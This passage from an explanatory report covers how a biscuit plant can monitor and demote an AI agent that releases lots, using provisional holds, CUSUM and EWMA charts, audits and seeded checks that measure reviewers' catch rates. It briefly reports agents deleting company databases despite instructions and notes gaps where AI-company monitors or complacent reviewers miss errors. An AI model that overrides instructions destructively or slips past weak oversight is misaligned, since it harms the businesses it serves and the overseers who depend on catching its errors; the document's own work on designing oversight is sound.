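With no critical errors in 1,000 decisions, the estimate is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. If the next decision is a critical error, it becomes 2/1,003, or about 0.2%. The estimate has doubled, but a manager could still say that the agent probably avoids such errors 99.8% of the time.

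The severity of the error is one reason to act anyway. The plant scores a critical false release at 1,000 harm points, so the rise in the estimate adds about 1,000 points of expected harm per 1,000 decisions. The 24 errors in the promotion record totaled 60 points.

The error is also strong evidence that the agent falls short of the plant's standard, though weak evidence of its exact error rate. An agent that met the standard of one critical false release in 250,000 lots would have a 0.4% chance of making such an error in its first 1,001 decisions.

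The most important reason to demote the agent after an error is that the cause may repeat. If the agent always applies a retest note to the wrong line, it will release nearly every lot with such a note after a failed test. The overall error rate stays low only because these lots are rare. Every copy of the agent has the same fault, on both lines and on every shift. A technician who misread a note would probably be more careful next time, but an agent may well repeat the mistake until someone changes its instructions, its software or the notes.

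Wang and colleagues found this kind of repetition when they reran 15 of their rebuilt incidents 30 times each with one model. Harm recurred in every incident that had produced it in the main tests, and in no others. Switching to another supplier's model may not help either. Across all the rebuilt incidents, five models from four companies made the reported mistakes in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the researchers removed the suspected cause.

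### Demoting on the event, on a confirmed cause, or provisionally

The plant can demote the agent as soon as a serious quality event involves one of the agent's lots. This is quick, but it also demotes the agent when a broken detector was at fault. If the plant requires a new promotion record of 1,000 checked decisions each time, every faulty detector will lead to ten days of full review, and staff will soon look for ways around the rule.

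Alternatively, the plant can wait until it has confirmed the cause. Waiting is fairer to the agent but riskier for customers. If the investigation takes five days and the technician checks a 20% sample, about 400 lots will go out unchecked in the meantime. Waiting also gives anyone who wants to keep the labour saving a reason not to finish the investigation.

A provisional hold avoids most of these problems. The plant lowers the agent's level immediately and investigates before deciding whether the agent was at fault. The lower level requires about 80 extra checks a day. If the investigation clears the agent, the plant restores its old level and keeps its evaluation history intact. If it confirms a critical error, the hold becomes a demotion. When the records already show that the agent ignored a failed test, the plant can skip the hold and demote the agent immediately.

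The hold needs a deadline, perhaps ten working days, after which an unexplained event also leads to demotion. Otherwise, poor records would protect the agent, because nobody could confirm that it was at fault. Leung and colleagues apply the same principle when they score an organisation's controls and evidence. They give the lower score whenever the evidence doesn't support the higher one.

Anyone on the shift should be able to start a hold, just as Bara's rules let anyone on the shift demote an agent. Bara also says that a team should be able to take a task back from an AI "without friction or stigma". That is easier with a provisional hold, since the person who starts it only has to suspect a problem.

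### Near misses and errors that reviewers catch

A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but didn't, because of a safeguard or luck. The plant's response should depend on whether the safeguard was certain to detect the error.

At *act after approval*, a technician checks every lot, so correcting proposals is routine. In Bara's invented software team, a reviewer finds code that passes its tests but implements the wrong business rule, and Bara treats this as supervision working properly. The biscuit plant should add such errors to the error profile and consider them at the next promotion, but it does not need an emergency demotion.

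At *act with sampled review*, reviewers check a random 20% sample, so they miss about four critical errors for every one they catch. The plant should therefore respond to a critical error in the sample as it would if the lot had reached a customer.

Bara is more lenient. After the sample misses a faulty unit test, the team raises the sampling rate from 15% to 25% but leaves the AI at its tier, because someone caught the fault before delivery. That is reasonable for a minor mistake in a unit test, but it would be a poor rule for metal contamination in food.

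*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 events, separates attacks that researchers have only demonstrated from events that caused real losses. The plant can similarly record the harm an error did separately from the harm it could have done. The demotion trigger should depend on the potential harm, because the agent made the same mistake whether or not the lot contained metal.

### Objections to acting on a single error

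A one-strike rule can demote an agent that was merely unlucky. However, an agent that met the plant's standard would make a critical error only about once in ten years, and the resulting demotion would require about 800 extra checks, a small burden compared with leaving a dangerous fault in place. The risk of demoting a good agent is a stronger objection to a rule that also covers minor errors, which even a good agent makes every week.

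Another objection is that people will stop reporting errors. This risk is serious because a technician who reports one may have to check 100 lots the next day instead of 20. In a 1990s study of hospital units, Amy Edmondson found more recorded medication errors in units with better-rated nurse managers, apparently because staff there felt safer reporting them. So if reports fall after a plant introduces a demotion rule, the agent has not necessarily improved.

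The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person files a report within ten days with a confidential system run by NASA. The plant can similarly protect technicians who report errors, and arrange extra staff for the days after a demotion. It should also have the warehouse system log errors automatically where possible, so that triggering a demotion does not depend on someone reporting them.

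A strict rule may also encourage managers to blame the technician who approved a release, because that would let the agent keep its level. Counting errors by what the agent proposed, as the promotion record does, removes this incentive. A careless approval may still need attention, but it is often a predictable result of how the work is set up, and telling one technician to concentrate harder will not make the next one more careful. Aquino describes research by Boston Consulting Group and a Boston University professor that found managers were less likely to review documents carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had produced them.

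Root-cause analysis looks for the underlying conditions that let an error happen, and is meant to keep an investigation from stopping at the nearest person. It should not stop at the agent either. Wang and colleagues found a headline that blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, although the broadcaster's investigation had blamed human error. Even when the agent is at fault, demoting it may leave other causes in place. The biscuit plant, for example, has to replace the broken sieve whatever it decides about the agent. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares the PocketOS and Replit deletions with a third at the company DataTalks.Club. In all three, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived because of a recovery system the agent could not reach.

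## Detecting when the error profile leaves its band

Most of the agent's errors are too minor to justify a demotion on their own, so the plant has to watch how often they happen. This is difficult because the count rises and falls even when nothing has changed. Suppose for now that the plant learns of every error on the day the agent makes it, for instance because a laboratory tests biscuits from every lot. The plant still needs a rule for how many errors are too many.

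### Common variation, special causes and control limits

Manufacturers monitor production for such changes with a set of methods called statistical process control. *The I′-chart* distinguishes common-cause variation, the ordinary fluctuation of a stable process, from special-cause variation, which signals that something identifiable has changed the process. At a steady error rate of 0.4%, the agent makes an average of two minor false releases in 500 decisions. By chance alone, it makes none in about 14% of such batches and four or more in another 14%. A manager who praised the agent for a batch with none and demoted it for a batch with four would be reacting to common-cause variation.

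A control chart plots the count over time, with control limits that a stable process rarely crosses. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* gives an example in which chance alone would put one point in a thousand above the upper limit. It describes such figures as arbitrary and leaves managers to choose one by deciding how often they are willing to search for a cause that isn't there.

A common shortcut sets the limit three standard deviations above the average. It works less well for rare errors, because their counts are skewed towards high values. In NIST's example, with an average count of 0.8, the count exceeds the limit by chance 0.9% of the time instead of 0.1%. For the plant's average of two, the limit is 6.2, so it takes at least seven errors to exceed it, which happens by chance in about 0.5% of batches.

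Drawing the limits on the chart also helps its readers. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*, a paper on control charts in hospitals, notes that people focus on the latest and most extreme points even when these are within ordinary variation.

### Limits from past performance and limits from harm

Control limits computed from an agent's own record can show that its error rate has changed. Whether the rate is acceptable depends on the promotion band, which is based on the harm the plant can tolerate. An agent that had always made minor false releases at 1.5% would look stable on a chart of its own past, but the plant should demote it because it is over the 1% limit. If another agent's rate rose from 0.4% to 0.8%, the change would be real but still inside the band, and the plant should look for its cause.

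Control limits that are regularly recalculated from recent data can miss a slow, harmful change. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested fixed and recalculated limits in a simulation of five AI agents that learned from one another. Limits fixed at the start raised repeated alarms as the agents went on learning. Limits recalculated from the latest 200 rounds avoided these alarms, and the chart still clearly showed when one agent shifted to giving bad answers over 10 rounds. When the same shift took 800 rounds, the limits moved with it, and the agent mostly escaped detection.

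Damp flour through the autumn is a slow change. If the plant recalculated its limits every month, each month's soft lots would shift the limits and make the next month's soft lots more likely to fall within them. The plant should keep the limits from the promotion record until it grants a new promotion.

### A window of 500 decisions

The simplest trigger counts errors in consecutive windows of a fixed size. Suppose the plant counts minor false releases in every 500 decisions, which take five working days at 100 lots a day. The rate was 0.4% at promotion and drifts to 1.2%, so the average count per window rises from two to six. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, gives the probability of each possible count.

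| | Demote at 5 or more errors | Demote at 7 or more errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged windows that cause a false alarm | 5% | 0.5% |
| Average time between false alarms | 95 working days | 1,100 working days |
| Windows at 1.2% that cause an alarm | 71% | 39% |
| Average detection delay | 7 working days | 13 working days |

The lower limit would demote a sound agent two or three times a year, while the higher one would do so about once in four years. But with the higher limit, a drifting agent would make about seven more minor false releases before the plant noticed the drift. The choice depends on how harmful a false demotion would be.

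These figures are optimistic in two ways. First, the rate of 0.4% comes from only four errors in 1,000 decisions. If the true rate was 0.6% all along, the limit of five would cause a false alarm in 18% of windows. Second, errors may cluster within shifts. With the within-shift correlation of 0.05 used earlier to calculate the effective sample size, false alarms at the same limit would rise from 5% to roughly 14%.

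The plant could also check the latest 500 decisions every day instead of waiting for a window to end. That would detect drift sooner, but it would cause roughly twice as many false alarms, because each extra check is another opportunity for random variation to push the error profile outside its band.

### The Bernoulli CUSUM

A window rule treats five errors in one afternoon like five errors spread over a week. It may also miss a cluster that straddles two windows. The Bernoulli CUSUM (cumulative sum) avoids both problems by updating a running score after every decision. "Bernoulli" means that each outcome has two possible values, here error or no error.

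The score compares two explanations of the record, the old rate *p*₀ = 0.4% and the worse rate *p*₁ = 1.2%. An error is three times as likely at the worse rate, so it adds

ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

A decision without such an error is slightly less likely at the worse rate, so it adds

ln((1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)) = ln(0.988 / 0.996) ≈ −0.008

The sum never falls below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a limit the plant has chosen. With a limit of 3, a short sequence might run like this:

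| Decisions | Sum afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 error | 1.10 |
| 150 correct | 0 (it would otherwise be −0.11) |
| 1 error | 1.10 |
| 50 correct | 0.70 |
| 1 error | 1.79 |
| 30 correct | 1.55 |
| 1 error | 2.65 |
| 40 correct | 2.33 |
| 1 error | 3.43, alarm |

The last four errors, within 124 decisions, are enough for an alarm, although four errors in a window of 500 would not have reached either limit. The sum was last at zero just before those four errors, so the technician can start looking for a cause in whatever changed at about that time.

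It takes about 136 correct decisions to cancel one error on the chart. Equal weights would make the chart almost useless. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in AI systems that store and reuse past solutions. Several of these systems decide whether to keep a solution by adding a point for each success and subtracting one for each failure. If a solution's failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, successes still outnumber failures, so its score keeps improving. To detect that change, the score should count a failure about seven times as much as a success.

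In their test, the researchers edited the facts behind questions so that 156 stored solutions became outdated. By the end, equal-vote counters had left about half of these in use, while a CUSUM with the proper weights had left 2%. Software could check the stored answers automatically, which made the setting much easier than a biscuit plant, but the arithmetic of the weights is the same.

### Average run length

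The average run length is the mean number of decisions before a chart raises an alarm. It should be long while the error rate is unchanged and short after the rate has risen. With a limit of 3, the CUSUM averages about 6,600 decisions (66 working days) between false alarms at an error rate of 0.4%. If the rate rises to 1.2%, the chart takes an average of about 465 decisions, or just under five working days, to detect the change.

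Raising the CUSUM's limit to 3.3 gives a fair comparison with the rule of five errors per window. Both then cause a false alarm about every 95 working days, but the CUSUM detects the drift in about five days instead of seven. With a limit of about 5.6, the CUSUM matches the false alarm rate of the rule of seven errors and detects the drift in about 10 days instead of 13.

False alarms come at nearly random times, so even though the average wait for one is 66 days, there is about a one-in-four chance of one in the first 20 days.

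A plant can find its limit without doing this calculation itself. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) describes choosing the limit for a target run length, either from an approximation or by simulating many sequences. *Choosing parameter values for a geometric CUSUM chart* provides tables for normal error rates from 4% down to 0.1%, with a method for extending them to 0.01%. The plant's tolerable rate for critical false releases, 0.0004%, is far below that. At such a rate, the first error is enough to raise an alarm, so the trigger for a single traceable error can replace a chart.

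The chart can sound an alarm while the rate is still inside the band. If minor false releases doubled to 0.8%, still below the 1% limit, the CUSUM with a limit of 3 would sound after about ten working days. The plant could instead design the chart to compare 1% with 2%, but if the true rate were 1.2%, the sum would fall on average, and the chart could take a very long time to detect the drift. The plant would do better to accept some early alarms and treat them as provisional holds.

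### EWMA charts and always-valid tests

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives the latest result a weight λ and shrinks the weight of all earlier results:

new average = λ × latest result + (1 − λ) × old average

With λ near 1, the chart depends almost entirely on the latest result, while with λ near 0 it also reflects many earlier results and performs much like a CUSUM, according to teaching notes from Montana State University. The chart plots an estimate of the current error rate, which is easier to discuss on a factory floor than a sum of logarithms.

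Lucas and Saccucci's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* credits the chart's inventor with showing that it is useful for detecting small shifts in an average. At the plant, it would suit a measurement such as moisture, which can rise gradually before any lot counts as soft. ASN's *Control charts*, which describes an international standard, recommends EWMA charts especially where production is slow, testing is expensive or safety is at risk.

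Comparisons on yes-or-no data mostly favour charts that carry past results forward. Reynolds and Stoumbos found that the Bernoulli CUSUM detects changes substantially faster than the traditional chart of error rates in grouped samples. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* simulated the detection of unnecessary bone scans. The grouped chart took an average of 23.0 quarters, the Bernoulli CUSUM 6.7 and an EWMA chart 5.5. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* cites a comparison by Neuburger in which each chart suited different changes and the CUSUM was notably quick to reveal rising rates of harm. Whether CUSUM or EWMA is faster therefore seems to depend on the change and the settings, so the plant should simulate both on its own rates.

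All these charts eventually raise a false alarm. An always-valid sequential test limits the chance of ever raising one, however often people check it. One such test keeps a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 3 after each error and by 0.992 after each decision without one. If the true error rate is 0.4%, the score's expected value stays at 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses the same inequality to decide when a language model can stop reasoning.

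The logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, so this is the same sum and the same limit as in the CUSUM, but without the floor at zero. Removing the floor delays detection in long-term monitoring. After a year of good work, the sum would be about −91, and the agent could then work at the 1.2% rate for about 180 working days before the sum reached the limit.

Always-valid tests therefore fit the promotion decision better, since managers may check the record every day and stop when they like the result. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) develops such a test that does not require independent decisions. Once the paper's software has certified a system, the certificate stays in place, even through 340 failures in a row, so the plant would still need a CUSUM or similar chart after the promotion.

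### Charts for language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should monitor deployed models for changes in error rates, refusals and other behaviour. Xie also warns against treating each answer as independent, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed results back into the model. After an alarm, operators may need to suspend old guarantees and rebuild them under the new conditions.

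Most of the applications work on a much shorter timescale than the plant's. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM alarms to catch an agent's failure while a task is running. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for the point in an answer where a model starts to make things up. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its CUSUM needed an average of 11 to 13 tokens (word fragments) to detect that point, compared with 31 for a simpler method and a theoretical minimum of about 1.3. The CUSUM average covers only the cases the chart caught, so it doesn't show how many the chart missed.

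The plant can take the same precaution as *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which compares five detectors on long conversations. The paper sets each detector's limit using only conversations without a change, then tests the detector on conversations with one. Adjusting a limit on the same drift used to test it would make the limit look better than it is.

*Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) suggests automatically lowering an agent's autonomy when a monitoring signal crosses its threshold, and keeping it lower until someone revalidates the agent. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting thresholds by weighing missed changes, false alarms, delay and reviewers' workload against one another. It also calls for every signal to have a prescribed action and a named person responsible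 for it.

### Errors that change type, and several charts at once

If false holds fall from 2.0% to 1.2% while minor false releases rise from 0.4% to 1.2%, the total error rate stays at 2.4%, so a chart of all errors would show no change. But the harm per 1,000 decisions rises from 60 points to 132. Separate charts for the two error types would show the shift.

A categorical CUSUM, which gives each type of outcome its own score, can do better still. For this shift, each minor false release adds 1.10, each false hold subtracts 0.51, and correct decisions leave the sum unchanged because they are equally common before and after. Evidence builds up about a third faster than on the chart for minor false releases alone. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) reports that this kind of chart has proved useful in public health surveillance. But it is designed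 to detect one particular shift. If minor false releases rose to 1.2% and false holds stayed at 2.0%, evidence would build up less than half as fast, so the plant should also keep the separate charts.

More charts bring more false alarms. If the plant ran ten independent charts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per window, at least one would sound in about 40% of windows with no real change. With ten CUSUMs like the one above, each with a limit of 3, a false alarm would come about every seven working days. Raising every limit to 5.3 would restore the interval to more than 66 days but add about four days to the detection delay.

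The plant could demote the agent only when a chart for one of the main error types signals a change, and start an investigation when a chart for a single product or shift does.

### Improvement outside the band

A chart can also detect falling rates. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, describes a two-sided CUSUM with one sum for deterioration and another for improvement.

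The plant can use the second kind of sum, or a simple window rule, for its lower limit on false holds. The drifting moisture sensor cut false holds from an average of ten per window to three. A rule that responds to three or fewer would raise a false alarm in about 1% of unchanged windows and catch the sensor fault in about 65% of affected ones. The chart for minor false releases does worse on the same fault. It catches 71% at a limit that raises false alarms in 5% of unchanged windows, and only 39% at the stricter limit. False holds are more common, so a change in their rate shows up sooner.

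A lower limit for minor false releases would give the plant almost no information, because even an unchanged agent makes none in about one window out of seven.

Recorded errors can fall for good reasons, such as better flour or clearer instructions for the agent. They can also fall because a sensor is faulty, the laboratory has changed its definition of a soft biscuit, or reviewers have stopped checking carefully. The plant should demote the agent only if an investigation finds that harmful errors have increased or that the plant can no longer measure them.

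### Correction rates in *The Digital Apprentice*

Weber and Taneja's scheme shows what an automatic trigger looks like when an organisation counts only corrections. For a window *W* of consecutive outputs on one skill, the correction rate is

ρ(*W*) = outputs a person had to correct / all outputs in *W*

The agent can be promoted only if a person authorises it and the agent's correction rate is both below a fixed limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the organisation has a validated way of scoring quality, enough of its outputs must also reach an acceptable score.

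Requiring improvement is odd when an agent is already good. An agent with no corrections three windows ago can never pass, because its rate cannot fall below zero. If the biscuit agent held steady at 12 corrections in 500 decisions, it would pass this part of the test only about 46% of the time, by chance. A limit on the rate, with an upper bound to allow for chance, would be enough.

Weber and Taneja set separate limits for automatic demotion on the correction rate and on how unfamiliar the inputs are. They use a rate so that ordinary noise does not make the agent switch back and forth between levels. The agent must pass the promotion test again and receive a new authorisation to regain its level. Weber and Taneja give no values for the window length or the limits, so readers cannot calculate the rule's false-alarm rate or detection delay from the paper.

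They list three possible causes of apparent drift. If the expert's way of working has changed, the agent needs new examples to learn from. If the agent has become worse, the organisation should return to an earlier version and review more of its work. If the standard of judgement has changed, the organisation should revise its scoring and recalculate the old results. At the plant, technicians might start correcting the agent more often because a new customer wants crisper biscuits, and the correction rate would rise even though the agent behaved as before. An automatic demotion would still be a reasonable precaution, but repairing the agent would waste time.

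The pilot scored a language model's professional advice from 0 to 1 on six qualities. The average was 0.717 when the model could only look up source material, and 0.957 after the researchers turned that material into explicit guidance on the expert's method and style. On questions about a new topic, the average fell to 0.930. That average hid two lower scores, 0.770 for giving a clear and realistic next step and 0.870 for staying within safe limits. Combining candidate answers in a different way raised the next-step score to 0.905 and brought the average back to 0.957.

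Weber and Taneja present the pilot as an illustration of the mechanism and report no confidence intervals, significance tests or measure of agreement between judges. The pilot used one body of material, and its scores predate any human validation of the answers. With so few prompts, a fall of 0.027 in the average could easily be chance.

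## Detecting drift when errors surface late or reviewers miss them

A CUSUM chart or a window rule can only count errors that someone has found. At *act after approval*, a technician who checks all 100 lots a day finds about six minor false releases a week if their rate rises to 1.2%. After promotion to *act with sampled review*, a random audit of 10% of decisions finds about one every eight working days at the same rate.

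Promotion therefore weakens the evidence for a later demotion. Under full review, the CUSUM with a limit of 3 detects this rise in about five working days. With a 10% audit, it takes about 47 working days, during which the agent makes about 56 minor false releases. The plant can lower the limit so that any two errors within about 135 audited decisions raise an alarm. This cuts the average delay to about 19 working days, but the agent still makes about 22 minor false releases before the alarm, and a false alarm occurs about every 85 working days.

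Little research addresses this problem. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents, and only 14 dealt mainly with whether an agent's behaviour remains valid over time.

### Other sources of evidence

The plant can add other evidence to its random audits, but each kind has its own delay and its own way of misleading people.

| Evidence | What it measures | Delay at the plant | How it can mislead |
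|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | The error rate across all lots | One day per lot, but weeks to collect enough errors | The auditor may miss errors |
| Risk-weighted audits | Errors in lots that look risky | One day per lot | The raw rate is too high, and errors in ordinary lots go unseen |
| Laboratory results | Whether the biscuits meet the specification | Two days for moisture, eight weeks for storage tests | A failed lot may not be the agent's error |
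| Customer complaints | Defects that customers notice and report | Weeks or months | Most customers with a soft biscuit never complain |
| Human overrides | Disagreement between technician and agent | None | The technician may be wrong or inattentive |
| Stated confidence | The agent's estimate that its answer is right | None | The agent can be confident and wrong |
| Input drift | Changes in the data the agent reads | Days | Harmless changes raise alarms, and some harmful ones leave the data unchanged |

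### Random and risk-weighted audits

A random audit gives every lot the same chance of selection, so the error rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the overall rate. But the technician spends most of their time checking lots with nothing wrong. A risk-weighted audit focuses on lots that are more likely to have problems, such as the first lots after a cleaning stop.

The plant can combine the two methods if it records each lot's chance of selection. Suppose 10 lots a day look risky and 90 look ordinary, and the technician audits five of each. After 20 days, the technician has found 8 errors in 100 risky lots and 1 error in 100 ordinary lots. The raw error rate is 4.5%, which is much too high. Each audited risky lot represents 2 lots and each audited ordinary lot represents 18, so the correct estimate is

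(8 × 2 + 1 × 18) / 2,000 = 1.7%

The estimate is unstable because one more error in an ordinary lot would raise it to 2.6%. But without the ordinary lots, the plant would have no estimate for 90% of its output.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar choice in reviewing US food-assistance payments. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it by adding ordinary review. Adding ordinary review helped because it can find errors in cases that the AI did not flag. That reason applies beyond this simulation, although the counts depend on assumed detection rates.

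Some AI companies rely almost entirely on flagged cases to oversee their own agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. If the monitors consistently overlook one type of error, those 50 transcripts will not reveal it.

### Held lots and released lots

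The plant investigates every lot the agent holds, because someone must decide what to do with it. The plant therefore finds nearly all false holds but only about a tenth of false releases.

This can make a worsening agent appear to improve. When the moisture sensor drifted, false holds fell from 20 to 6 per 1,000 decisions, while minor false releases rose from 4 to 12. With a 10% audit, the plant would know of about 20 errors before the drift and 7 after it, even though the harm more than doubled.

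To correct for this, the plant should divide the number of false releases it finds by the share of released lots it audits. One false release in a 10% audit then counts as ten. The technician should also examine held and released lots in the same way. A technician who breaks open biscuits from held lots but only reads the paperwork for released ones will miss soft biscuits whose records look normal.

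### Laboratory results and complaints

Laboratory results and complaints do not depend on the technician who reviews the agent's decisions. But they arrive late, so recent production looks better than it was. Suppose customers have made 6 complaints so far about biscuits packed in March, and for earlier months' biscuits only half of the complaints had arrived by this stage. The plant should expect about 12 in total. It should compare March's count with the counts for earlier months at the same stage, and record lots still waiting for a laboratory result as unknown rather than sound.

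Complaints can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the biscuits, such as a new telephone number on the pack. They capture a larger share of serious defects, because a customer who has had an allergic reaction is much more likely to report it, but they arrive after the harm has happened.

### Overrides and stated confidence

An override is a reviewer's decision to change what the agent did. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* uses the override rate as one measure for promotion, and patterns of overrides trigger a review that can lead to demotion. Overrides are available immediately, but they record disagreements, which may not be errors. *Human review*, guidance from the UK data-protection regulator (ICO), recommends logging each override with its reasons. With such a log, the plant could tell whether a technician overrode the agent because it misread a moisture reading or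 because the technician dislikes pale biscuits.

After the agent is promoted, technicians can override only the lots they review, so overrides may fall simply because they are reviewing fewer lots. The plant should divide overrides by reviewed lots, not by all lots.

The agent's stated confidence is available for every lot. The network agents in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* pass an incident to a person when their confidence is low, but the paper gives no figures for how well confidence matches accuracy. The plant can measure that match in its audits. If the agent stated 99% confidence for 300 audited lots and was wrong about 9, its error rate on those lots was 3% rather than the 1% its confidence implied. Confidence would be little help with the faulty moisture sensor, because dry readings make a soft lot look like an easy case.

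### An input-drift measure

The plant can also compare the data the agent reads now with the data from its promotion record. This comparison does not require knowing whether any decision was correct, so the plant can make it before laboratory results arrive. The draft Annex 22 for medicine manufacturing also covers input monitoring.

One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts readings into bins and adds up this quantity for each bin:

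(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

For the moisture content of the flour, the calculation might look like this:

| Flour moisture | Share at promotion | Share this month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 13% | 30% | 15% | 0.10 |
| 13% to 14% | 50% | 40% | 0.02 |
| Above 14% | 20% | 45% | 0.20 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.33 |

If the shares had not changed, the PSI would be zero. A rule of thumb from credit scoring is that a PSI below 0.1 means the shares are stable and one above 0.25 means a large change, so the damp flour would stand out.

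These thresholds are unreliable for small samples. With ten bins, 1,000 old readings and 100 new ones, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.1. If the 100 new lots all came from four deliveries of flour, their readings are closer to four independent readings than 100, and chance can produce a much higher PSI.

A high PSI also does not show that the agent is making more errors. A new flour supplier might change the readings without affecting the biscuits. Conversely, a badly sealed pack can make biscuits soft without changing anything the agent reads. When drift is gradual, the plant could therefore audit more of the affected lots for a week before deciding whether to demote the agent, rather than demoting it at once as Weber and Taneja's scheme would. The audit takes less work than demotion and would show whether errors have increased.

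### A falling correction rate

Any error count that depends on a reviewer combines the agent's performance with the reviewer's:

correction rate = agent's error rate × reviewer's catch rate

A fall in the correction rate from 2.4% to 1.2% could therefore come from halving either factor. The problem affects many organisations. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

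Reviewers have good reasons to look less closely at an agent that is usually right. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experimental research on people who work with automated systems and concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Promoting the agent can easily create this situation, because the plant will want to give the technician other work in the hours saved.

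Rare errors are also harder to notice than common ones. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The difference was even larger in a screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

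At the plant, soft lots are in the first range and undeclared allergens are probably in the second, so technicians may be worst at catching the most dangerous errors. But the plant cannot simply adopt these percentages, because reading a lot's records with a checklist is different from searching an image.

Telling reviewers to take more time may not be enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including working in pairs and forcing slower responses. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses in a 60-person experiment to lapses of attention. This may explain why forcing slower responses did not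 help, since people's minds can still wander when they respond slowly.

Studies of people reviewing AI output find similar problems. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent and six programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they resolved just 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

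Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. The plant may therefore learn more from review times than from technicians' confidence, although participants probably spent some of the extra time fixing the defect after finding it.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These groups had just 12 and 6 people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the pattern holds at the plant, a technician who has just caught a bad lot will not stay alert for long.

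Whether reviewers catch errors also depends on how they check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people worked with agents that operate a computer, and the result was wrong in 16 of 31 attempts across three tasks. Many participants looked mainly at the final result rather than the steps behind it. A technician who checks only whether the biscuits look right would miss a failed metal-detector test in the log.

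### Seeded checks and the catch rate

The plant can separate the agent's error rate from the technician's catch rate by inserting known errors, called seeded checks, into the review queue. Airports use this method to monitor baggage screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that software projects images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. Screeners learn at once that the image was a test, and must retrain if their monthly results fall below a standard. The ICO suggests a similar "mystery shopping" exercise to check that human review of AI decisions is meaningful.

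Dividing the observed error rate by the catch rate gives an estimate of the true error rate. Suppose that over 60 working days the technician audits 600 lots and finds 5 minor false releases, a rate of 0.83%. This is inside the promotion band, whose limit is 1%. Over the same period, the plant seeds 40 records of soft lots and the technician catches 28, or 70%. The corrected rate is

0.83% / 0.70 = 1.2%

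which is outside the band. The calculation assumes that a second technician has confirmed the five errors, since false reports would make the rate too high.

With only 40 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 53% to 83%, which gives a corrected error rate between 1.0% and 1.6%. Having only five real errors adds more uncertainty. The plant should treat the result as a strong reason to audit more lots, but not as proof that the agent has left its band.

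The correction also depends on how hard the seeded errors are to catch. If the technician caught all 20 obvious errors and only 8 of 20 subtle ones, the average is still 70%. But if the agent's real errors are all subtle, the relevant catch rate is 40% and the corrected error rate is 2.1%. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted errors of different severity into scientific papers, and almost every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant ones on average. Catch rates also varied by type of error. One reviewer found about 53% of numerical errors but only 9% of citation errors. The plant should copy its seeded errors from mistakes the agent has made and calculate a separate catch rate for each type.

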